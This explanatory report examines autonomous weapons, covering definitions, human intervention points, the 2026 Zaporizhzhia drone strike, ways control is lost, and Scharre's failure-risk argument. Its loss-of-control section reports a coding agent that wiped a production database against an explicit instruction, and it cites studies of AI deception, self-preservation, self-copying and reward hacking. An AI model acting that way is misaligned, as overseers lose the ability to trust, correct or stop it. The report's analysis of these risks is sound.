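# Autonomous weapons with minimal human intervention: loss of control and predictability

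## What an autonomous weapon is, and where people can intervene

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Engaging a target means using force against it once, for instance by firing at it or by flying into it and exploding. Most definitions include landmines, even those triggered by a simple pressure plate. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to strike is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its electronics. Some autonomous weapons use artificial intelligence (AI) and, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out, others do not.

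Governments have argued about these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Critics claim that the less people can intervene, the more likely a weapon is to escape its users' control or end up serving the enemy. Judging that claim requires knowing when a person can intervene and which of those opportunities autonomy removes.

### Three definitions

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without "further intervention by an operator". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines it as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After activation, the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile". In September 2026, the UN's Group of Governmental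 Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) settled on a definition of a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without its operator intervening.

All three definitions depend on what the weapon can do after someone switches it on. None requires AI or the absence of people. The American text expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a gun that a sailor is watching and can stop is still an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this family of definitions is too broad for most purposes, since it includes landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. They also consider the UN wording too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment can still kill if debris falls on a town.

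It is hardest to decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous when people have partly chosen the target. The ICRC does not count weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already picked. The chair of the expert group draws a similar line in an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript. A weapon falls under the definition if personnel set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The chair distinguishes this from attacking a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves.

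### From design to impact

An army might want to use a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until a target appears, against air-defence radars.

People first intervene at the design stage, when engineers choose the weapon's sensors and write the target profile, which is the signal, shape, heat or speed that will count as an enemy radar. Lawyers then review whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and testers try it in conditions similar to combat. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft of the UN group's work, lists legal review and testing among the steps states should take before deployment.

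Next, a commander limits the mission. The draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. For our munition, these might be two models of radar, forty minutes, a square twenty kilometres on each side and one strike.

Someone then launches the munition. In the ICRC's view, the attack legally begins at activation, because the weapon can strike without further human action. The user does not choose which object will trigger the strike, and probably will not know when or where it will happen. The commander therefore has to judge beforehand every strike the munition might make, anywhere in the box and at any time during the forty minutes.

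The standard for that judgement is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Later sections rely on three of its rules:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
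- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

The choice of target type greatly affects whether an attack complies with the principle of distinction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts tanks, warships and military radars, which are military by nature, with a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers. Half an hour after launch, the radar will still be a lawful target, but the bus may be carrying civilians again.

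While the munition circles, an operator with a working radio link can watch its video, shrink the search area or cancel the attack. People disagree about how much of this counts as "intervention". In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (JURIST), international law lecturer Elliot Winter cites Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of the debate. Some contributors ask only for the ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack. Others ask for "sufficient time" to do so, and the strictest want direct control at all times. A munition in the last second of its dive might meet the loosest of these standards but would not meet the strictest.

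The last way to intervene is to abort the attack. The UN draft calls for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to carry a mechanism to destroy or disarm itself. An operator can deactivate a weapon in response to new information, such as a school bus pulling up beside the target radar, whereas a self-destruct timer is set before launch and can't respond to the bus. After impact, people can investigate the strike but can no longer stop it.

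### In, on and out of the loop

People usually classify these weapons by the role a person plays in the final steps of this sequence. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot engage until that person approves, and *on the loop* if the weapon will engage unless that person stops it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can stop the weapon once it is active.

These labels leave out how long the person has to intervene. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile and an operator watching a loitering munition circle are both "on the loop". If the ship's radar picks up the missile fifteen kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in fifty seconds, and the crew will spend some of that time working out what it is. The operator may have ten minutes.

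The labels also leave out what the person knows. Someone who approves a coloured box on a screen, with no view of the scene and no idea why the software drew the box, is formally in the loop but may add very little. (A later section covers whether supervisors can use the time and displays they get.) A label can also change in mid-flight. If the enemy jams the radio, an operator who was on the loop is now out of it, even though no one on the operator's side decided that.

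Finally, the labels don't cover what people decide before activation. A munition that can't be recalled but searches for one model of radar over empty sea for ten minutes could do fewer unwanted things than a supervised one that searches a city for "vehicles" all afternoon.

### Fielded weapons, by how much intervention remains

Ship and missile defences keep a person most closely involved in an attack. A close-in weapon system, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them automatically. An active protection system defends a tank in the same way. Crews supervise these weapons as they work and can cancel or suspend an attack. According to the ICRC, landmines aside, people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in this way, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and most operate only where civilians are absent.

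How much a loitering munition relies on an operator depends on the model and sometimes on the operating mode. With some, an operator picks the target on video. Others need no operator after launch, the standard example being Israel's Harpy, which dives on sources of radar emissions. That is why the ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous. It also cites them as a sign that armed forces are moving from defensive to offensive uses of autonomous weapons, against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places.

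Some drones can home in on a target on their own after losing their link to the pilot, who can then no longer intervene. Some of these drones follow the particular vehicle the pilot marked before the video feed was lost, and the ICRC would not call them autonomous weapons. Others search for anything that fits a category. The two types can look alike from the ground because the difference is in their software, which makes it harder to work out from wreckage or video what happened.

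Swarms would leave people the least control over any single engagement. An operator gives the swarm a task, and the aircraft exchange data to divide it among themselves. The ICRC lists swarming among the capabilities armed forces are developing, not among the autonomous weapons already in use.

### What is documented in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented offensive case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, its software selected the exact target, most likely some propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. *The New York Times* first reported the story on 24 August. Other outlets mostly retell that report, so they add little further evidence. Among the fullest versions is *Vom trăi într-un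 film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

The evidence that no pilot steered the drone at the end seems fairly strong. The wreckage held a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*. There is also good evidence that the software could recognise kinds of object. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read the recognition code because it was unencrypted. The claim about the propane tanks is an inference by experts. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) shows that the sources of the findings included Ukrainian military officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed that the computer was one of its Jetson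 Orin modules, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, but the module is a general-purpose product, and its presence shows only what a drone could do.

Several outlets called the drone "fully autonomous" in their headlines, including Meduza in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the *Times* that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. But in her analysis, as Newsbeast summarises it, the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. The definitions do not settle whether the drone was fully autonomous either. The software selected the target if it was a tank, but if it was the station, people selected it and the software only found an aim point.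 The missing antenna matters more for control than the label does, because without an antenna nobody could have called the drone off.

The evidence on other Russian drones is weaker. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites Ukrainian officials as saying that two more models, the V2U and the MS001, have the same Nvidia module. Ukraine also says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. 24 Chasa reports that until recently both sides mostly used machine vision for the last part of the flight, to steer a drone into a target that an operator had already chosen.

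Claims about Ukraine's own weapons need the same caution. The news site Komentari reported that a Ukrainian AI system in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers by itself. Kot's *Такого нападу на Україну ще ніколи не було* mentions the story but gives no supporting evidence, so it is only an unverified lead.

In JURIST, Winter gives Bullfrog as an example of autonomy in fielded weapons. He describes it as a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. The US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog in July 2026, but selection does not mean that it has been fielded, and a system that aims automatically may still need a person to fire.

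The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. Such software can still do great harm if people trust it too readily. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor feeds and algorithms for human operators. An executive at Palantir, the company that built it, has called it "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two academics, write in Asia Times that decision-support software influences human judgement, while an autonomous weapon takes over the targeting itself. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also separates the two, citing Ukraine for autonomous weapons and Iran and Gaza for "military AI more broadly". News reports often blur the distinction. Al-Monitor (2026), for example, refers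 to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, a phrase that could cover many kinds of system.

### Why armed forces want less intervention

Speed is the oldest reason, and it is hard to argue against for defence. If a ship has fifty seconds to stop several missiles, a crew that must approve each shot may lose the ship. Speed applies poorly as a reason for attacks on stationary targets. It cannot explain why the Zaporizhzhia drone flew without a pilot, because the target was a petrol station.

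A newer reason for autonomy is that it lets a few people launch many drones. A pilot generally flies one drone at a time, and pilots take months to train and are targets too. An army that can launch fifty drones with two people has removed one of the main limits on the size of an attack. The defender then faces more objects than a crew can sort through, which is an argument for automating the defence as well.

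In Ukraine, the pressing reason to make drones autonomous is jamming. Both armies transmit radio noise along the front that cuts the link between pilot and drone and disrupts satellite navigation. International Business Times Australia reports that the V2U navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, which Ukrainian intelligence believes is Russia's response to the jamming. A drone without an antenna has no radio link to jam. However, a pilot can still control a drone without radio. Both sides also fly drones connected to the operator by a thin optical fibre, which can't be jammed but adds weight and reduces range.

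## What it means to control a weapon, and the ways control is lost

People control a weapon when they can bring about the effects they intend and prevent the ones they do not. They lose control when they lose either ability. They can control a weapon without being able to steer it after launch. A marksman cannot steer a bullet in flight, but she has controlled it well enough if it hits what she aimed at. Similarly, a drone without an antenna can still be under control, even though its pilot cannot communicate with it after takeoff.

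### The parts of control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. They say control requires goals that people can set and change, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), on hazard analysis for AI, gives a similar list from safety engineering: a goal, actions that can steer the process, up-to-date information about it, and a model of how it works.

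These lists can be reduced to four requirements for controlling a weapon: an intention, knowledge of what the weapon will do, a means to direct or stop it, and time to use that means. Chin and colleagues treat reaction time as one kind of capacity, but it is listed separately here because it matters so much for weapons. Any of the four can fail while the other three hold, as the radar-hunting munition from the previous section shows.

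Suppose the commander's order was only to "suppress air defences", and nobody decided whether that includes a radar parked in a hospital courtyard. The operator can see the radar and has a working link and ten minutes to decide, but still has no basis for choosing because there is no settled intention to carry out.

Users lack the knowledge they need for control if they are wrong about what the munition will treat as an enemy radar. A civilian weather radar might match the target profile, and an operator who does not know this has no reason to press the abort button. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites two relevant mathematical results. Conant and Ashby proved that every effective regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the uncertainty about that system by at most one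 bit more than it could without the information. An operator needs three bits to tell eight equally likely targets apart. If the display shows only "target found", the operator gets none of those bits and can select among the targets no better with the abort button than by a decision made before launch.

The operator loses the means to intervene if the enemy jams the link. They may know about a school bus beside the radar and have eight minutes to spare, but can no longer cancel the strike. The means can also be too crude. For example, an abort button only lets the operator cancel the strike or let it continue, which does not help if the strike has to go ahead but land forty metres to the left. In the last second of the dive, the operator has too little time to intervene, even if the link works and they know exactly what is wrong.

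The parts of control can partly make up for one another. The more precisely someone can predict what a weapon will do, the less they need to be able to stop it, and vice versa. The main dispute about autonomous weapons is how far knowing beforehand what a weapon will do can replace the ability to intervene afterwards.

Control also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues treat it as a function of a goal and a system, so people can have control of a system for one goal but not for another. A crew that switches its missile defence to automatic has more control over whether the ship survives, but less over whether the gun fires at a friendly aircraft. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. This is a serious objection to the claim that less intervention always means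 less control, though it is weaker when waiting for a person does little harm.

### Five ways to lose control

The simplest way to lose control of a weapon is a malfunction, such as a stuck fin or a sensor misreading, that stops the weapon from doing what its designers built it to do. Officials use the word "failure" much more broadly. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists human error, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among its causes. That makes sense for an official who wants fewer unintended engagements whatever the cause, but it groups together problems that need quite different remedies.

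An enemy can capture a weapon by taking over its command link or by steering it through what it senses. The captured weapon may still work perfectly, but under the enemy's control.

Systems can also interact in ways nobody intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method that treats accidents as breakdowns of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, and through which signals, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as intended. For example, two allied ships might have automatic missile defences that both work as designed. One ship fires an interceptor,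 the other classifies it as an incoming missile and shoots it down, and the real missile gets through.

A person may hold a veto over a weapon without being able to use it meaningfully. An officer might have a working veto button but only four seconds to decide and no way of checking what the software found. This loss of control is easy to miss because the officer is still formally in charge. AI researchers describe a related "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until the decisions are too complex or opaque to oversee.

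Finally, a system may competently pursue an aim its users did not give it, which is different from malfunctioning. If engineers train a drone in a simulation where every vehicle is military and the parked ones are easiest to hit, it may learn to target parked vehicles of any kind. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They use the term reward hacking when a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate such "misalignment" from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to occur occasionally even if someone solved the alignment problem.

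Less intervention probably does not make parts break more often. It does remove the person who might notice a fault and stop the next shot, so a malfunction can do more harm even if it is no likelier. Unplanned interactions plausibly become both likelier and worse. People are slow, and their slowness leaves gaps in which a strange exchange between two automatic systems can die out. (Crews also misread each other and fire on their own side, so putting people back in does not remove the problem.)

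Operating without a radio link could make a weapon either harder or easier for an enemy to capture. The enemy has no link to take over, but the weapon's users can neither notice that someone is misleading its sensors nor call it back.

An unusable veto can arise only where some human intervention remains. It becomes more likely as armies stop requiring a person to approve each strike and instead only let them cancel strikes, while each person supervises more weapons. Removing the person entirely ends this form of loss, but it also removes the control that the veto was supposed to provide.

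Whether a weapon pursues an unintended aim depends more on its software than on how many people are watching it. A program that matches signals against two models of radar can hardly be said to have aims at all. When software makes its own plans, each check an army removes is one fewer chance to notice that those plans serve an unintended aim.

The critics' claim is therefore most convincing for unplanned interactions and for the harm a malfunction does. It is least convincing for capture.

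### The military meaning and the AI-safety meaning

When soldiers speak of losing control of a weapon, they often mean that someone else has gained control of it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) told designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers an enemy who disrupts a weapon without commanding it. Chin and colleagues quote an older military definition of "control" as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Such authority can also pass to someone else. But military usage varies. Stix and colleagues found American defence documents that apply "loss of control" to stolen information and mishaps in air combat as well as to captured weapons.

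In AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to a system that nobody controls. Stix and colleagues compare two definitions that large groups of experts and officials negotiated. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, referring to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

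Whether a past incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and Chin and colleagues mention agents that inadvertently shut down Amazon cloud services while working on the code. The database case fits the European definition but not the International AI Safety Report's, because people easily regained control.

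*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control events from public sources, treats loss of control as a matter of degree and quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They call the mildest events "deviation", severe but containable ones "bounded" loss of control, and human extinction "strict" loss of control. A deviation can cause up to about $1.4 billion in damage, so a weapon that killed everyone on a civilian bus would probably count as one. The scale suits planning for national disasters, but it is too coarse for weapons, where a single wrongful strike matters.

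*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a stricter test that applies to single actions. Let $s_t$ be the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action the system takes, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ the set of actions its operator has authorised in that situation. Control is lost if $a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Investigators can check this against records without guessing what went on inside the software. The test's weakness for weapons is that the result depends on how the commander worded the authorisation. If it covered "any vehicle in the square", a strike on an ambulance there would not count as a loss of control. The test also excludes wrongful strikes that an operator blocked in time, which is reasonable for counting losses, but these near misses are valuable warnings.

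In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) treat control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They examined how strong the evidence is for the most worrying version, an AI system that seeks power and resists correction. They identified eight properties that threat models associate with such a system, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself, and assessed 19 studies that had tested for them. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered that property's full scope, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

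They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties received the same grade. The evidence on self-copying conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is operating) leaned against it. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. The studies covered general-purpose systems available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to newer models and a worse one to weapons.

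The AI-safety meaning would apply to a weapon only if several conditions held at once. Its software would need aims broad enough that resisting its users would help achieve them. It would also need ways of acting beyond a single strike, such as access to other weapons or to the network that launches them. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting an AI system's permissions to the minimum its task requires, which would block much of this. Finally, the system would have to keep going after people tried to stop it. A munition with one warhead and forty minutes of fuel cannot stay out of control for long, though it can still kill people nobody meant to kill.

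Software that coordinates many weapons is a likelier candidate. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are incompatible with human judgement and control in lethal settings, because the features that attract armed forces, such as initiative, interpretation and memory, also displace the people who are supposed to decide. The argument does not show that such an agent would resist being switched off.

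Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that smaller wars could make loss of control over advanced AI more likely. Armies might deploy systems hastily and use them to cover staff shortages, and problems are harder to spot in wartime. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, and it applies only if the warring parties obtain highly capable AI. Much also depends on whether the pressure to deploy quickly outweighs an army's preference for predictable weapons.

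Chin and colleagues avoid choosing between the two meanings. In their account, people can lose control because an AI system disrupts what they are doing, even if nobody and nothing else takes over. This account fits most of what could go wrong with an autonomous weapon better than either an enemy takeover or a machine beyond anyone's control.

### Four hard cases

Soldiers who lay a landmine to stop an enemy column next week know what will set it off. While they watch the road and keep a map of the minefield, they control the mine fairly well, even though they cannot interrupt an explosion. Ten years later, the mine works exactly as before, but the war is over, the soldiers have gone home, and a farmer steps on it. Control has been lost because the soldiers' intention has lapsed and nobody is in a position to act on a new one. Any claim that a weapon is under control therefore needs to specify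 the time it refers to.

A homing torpedo can circle back towards the submarine that fired it because its rudder has jammed, which is a malfunction, or because it has turned to search and followed the nearest propeller noise, as its designers intended. In the second case, the crew controlled the torpedo by choosing when and where to fire, but they did not know where it would search. The Department of Defense says that munitions which lock on after launch rely on tactics and procedures to keep everything but the selected targets out of the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it covers when it switches on.

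A missile that follows a decoy into empty sea has been captured, in the sense that the enemy steered it through its sensors. Its users did not achieve the effect they intended, though they caused no harm they wanted to avoid. If the decoy draws the missile into a ferry, they have caused such harm as well. It would be odd to say that an army loses control with every miss, and the word "reliably" in Chin and colleagues' definition avoids that conclusion. An army that expects three missiles in ten to miss, and fires enough to compensate, is still in control of the attack. It loses control if the enemy finds a decoy that works nearly every time.

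The hardest case is the drone that loses its link and then does what its users planned. By the test in *The Missing Boundary*, they never lost control, because the drone did nothing unauthorised, yet they could not have prevented anything it did after the link failed. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, a weapon that loses communications must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. A weapon that follows this rule could still hit a bus that pulls up beside the chosen target. If the users had good grounds to expect that the drone would hit that target and nothing else in its remaining six minutes, they controlled it much as the marksman controls her bullet. Video of the strike would look the same whether they had those grounds or were just lucky that the street was empty.

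## Why less intervention could turn a fault into many wrongful attacks

When fewer people can intervene, a fault can do more harm even if it is no more likely to occur, because the weapon keeps attacking until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, fuel or targets. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He leaves law and ethics aside, assumes the weapon attacks lawfully under most conditions, and asks what happens when it fails.

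### Scharre's argument

Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with the same weapon when it must wait for a person to approve each target. He separates the chance that a weapon fails from its "damage potential", the harm it could do before an operator can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to step in.

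He starts from the premise that complex systems eventually fail. He cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave at least 2,000 errors. Most would presumably never matter, but testers cannot try every combination of states the software might enter, so they cannot be sure which ones will.

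Identical weapons also share their faults. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, a fault that testing had missed shut down all their onboard computers. Shared faults can also arise without a coding mistake. ARI, an American advocacy group, says in a 2026 paper that machine-learning systems become unreliable, without any warning sign, when conditions differ from their training data. For example, it says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse over Russia or Germany. If an army moved a hundred drones with the same model to a front that differed from its training data, all hundred would become unreliable on the same day.

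Requiring human approval for each attack gives the operator a chance to refuse a second wrongful strike. Scharre does not claim that it prevents the first, since the operator may learn of the fault only from the result. Without approval, the weapon keeps attacking until someone notices, works out what is wrong and stops it. Scharre concludes that the autonomous version has a worse worst case, even if it fails less often.

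He illustrates this with four ways of attacking radars, all using the same sensor and the same faulty software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew already knows or suspects is there. It can hit the wrong object only if that object is in its narrow field of view during that time, and the crew can then stop firing HARMs. Israel's Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across something it misidentifies, but it can destroy only one object. A reusable drone that asks permission before each launch might waste one missile before its controller stops trusting it. A reusable drone that does not ask could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it had no missiles left.

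### An invented fleet

An example with made-up numbers shows how much each of these factors matters. Suppose an army has 100 identical drones in the air, each attacking twice an hour, and a software fault makes 10% of their attacks wrongful. The army needs half an hour to discover the fault and recall the drones. In that time the drones make 100 attacks, 10 of them wrongful.

| Arrangement | Attacks the software starts | Wrongful attacks carried out |
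|---|---|---|
| Radio link, recall after half an hour | 100 | 10 |
| No link, fuel for two hours | 400 | 40 |
| No link, preset limit of one attack per drone | 100 | 10 |
| A person approves each attack and catches 80% of the errors, recall after half an hour | 100 | 2 |

All four results come from one formula. Let $N$ be the number of weapons, $r$ the attacks each one makes per hour, $T$ the hours until recall or empty tanks, $k$ the most attacks each weapon may make, $p$ the share of attacks that the fault makes wrongful, and $c$ the share of those errors that a person catches. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

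$$W = N \times \min(rT,\ k) \times p \times (1-c).$$

Better software lowers $p$. Removing approval sets $c$ to zero, and removing the link lengthens $T$. Autonomy may also raise $N$, because one of its attractions is that a few people can launch many weapons. Scharre compares a single autonomous weapon with an otherwise identical one that needs human approval. That comparison leaves out any increase in $N$, so it probably understates the difference between an autonomous force and a human-approved one.

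Half an hour leaves little time to recognize the fault and recall the drones. With 200 attacks an hour and one in ten wrongful, a wrongful attack happens every three minutes on average. Someone has to report it, someone else has to suspect the software rather than bad luck or a bad target list, and a commander has to give up a hundred drones in the middle of a battle because of that suspicion. The recall order may also fail. Scharre notes that the crew of a ship or vehicle can physically disable a gun beside them, while remote supervisors depend on software and a radio link, and whatever went wrong with the weapon may have affected those too.

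Approval looks best in the table, but that depends heavily on the 80% figure. One person approving all 200 attacks an hour would have 18 seconds for each. ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The rule would change nothing in this example, because the approver already has more than three times as long. The result depends on whether the screen shows anything that would reveal the error. How well supervisors perform is covered in a later section.

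Approval also helps if the communications link fails, which the table does not show. A drone with a person in the loop then stops attacking, while one with a person on the loop may carry on. Scharre sorts weapons by what they do when communications fail. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already authorised, a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one, like the drones in the row with 40 wrongful attacks, may attack new targets it finds.

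Limiting each drone to one attack contains the damage as well as a recall would, and it works without a radio. This is a good argument against the view that autonomous weapons must get out of control. Ammunition and fuel already cap the damage a weapon can do, and commanders can also limit where and for how long it operates. A Harpy can attack only once by design. Scharre accepts these points, so he includes magazine size and range in a weapon's damage potential.

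However, the limits also reduce the number of proper attacks. Over two hours, the uncapped fleet would make 360 and the capped one only 90, a difference that will matter to a commander who is losing. Some limits also survive a fault better than others. A drone with two missiles cannot fire a third, whatever its software does, whereas a boundary on a digital map works only while the drone can locate itself accurately. And a limit on each weapon does not limit how many weapons the army launches. If nobody learns that the first hundred drones attacked the wrong things, the army will launch another hundred. Such errors are more likely to go unnoticed with single-use munitions that have no communications link, because they send nothing back and destroy themselves on impact.

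### If machines make fewer mistakes

People make terrible mistakes in war, and some commit atrocities. A program that never gets tired or angry might attack the wrong target less often than they do. Scharre grants that autonomous systems may outperform people under normal conditions, but argues that people's errors vary. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time, but copies of a program do.

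To extend the example, suppose a force makes 400 attacks a day. When people choose the targets, 2% of the attacks are wrongful and the errors are independent, so an average day has 8 wrongful attacks and a day with more than 20 is very rare. With autonomous weapons, only 0.5% are wrongful, or 2 a day, except on one day in a hundred, when the shared fault brings the total to 40. Over a hundred days, there are about 800 wrongful attacks when people choose the targets and about 238 with autonomous weapons. The autonomous weapons make far fewer wrongful attacks on average, but a day with 40 would practically never happen if people chose the targets.

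In this example, anyone who cares only about the total number of wrongful attacks should choose the machines, and Scharre's argument gives no reason to choose otherwise. The case for people depends on wrongful attacks doing more harm when they happen close together, which they could. Forty in two hours might destroy a brigade's own air defences or convince a neighbouring country that it is under attack, while the same forty spread over three weeks would do neither. An enemy who can trigger the fault can also choose the day on which the attacks happen.

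Scharre also overstates the contrast between varied people and uniform machines. People who look at the same screen, have the same training and rely on the same software can make the same mistakes. The Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 (discussed in a later section) belonged to a community that, according to the US Army's own investigation, trusted its system without question. If approvers accept whatever the software proposes, their errors are no longer independent, and the 80% falls towards zero.

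The one-in-a-hundred figure is the hardest part of the example to know in practice. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were closer to the truth. An army choosing between the two forces in the example would not know whether the fault comes once in a hundred days or once in ten thousand, and its estimate may come from people with an interest in the weapon.

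### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre's claim that failure is only a matter of time comes from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow called some accidents "normal" because they result from the way a system is put together, even when its operators are competent and careful, not because they are frequent. The systems that produce them are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one immediately spreads to the next. People usually have time to work out what is happening in a system that is only complex, but if it is also tightly coupled, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them.

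Perrow's main example was the nuclear power station at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and no water reached the reactor. A repair tag hung over the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars.

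All the loitering munitions in a fleet of a hundred can misread a radar in the same way because they carry the same software. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan suffered one in 2011, when a single tsunami knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators. An error in one munition does not spread to the others, as a fault can within a reactor. Perrow's theory fits swarms better, because their aircraft exchange data. One aircraft's false detection can become a target for all of them within a second, and people watching the swarm may not be able to tell where the error began.

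In Perrow's terms, a person who approves each attack puts slack back into the system. Scharre points to C-RAM, the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the airspace around them as off limits, and a person checks that each target really is a rocket or shell before the gun fires, so a wrongful shot would have to get past both. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is more doubtful about such backups because they add parts that interact in new and hidden ways. They can also encourage operators to take risks, because everyone assumes that something else will catch the error.

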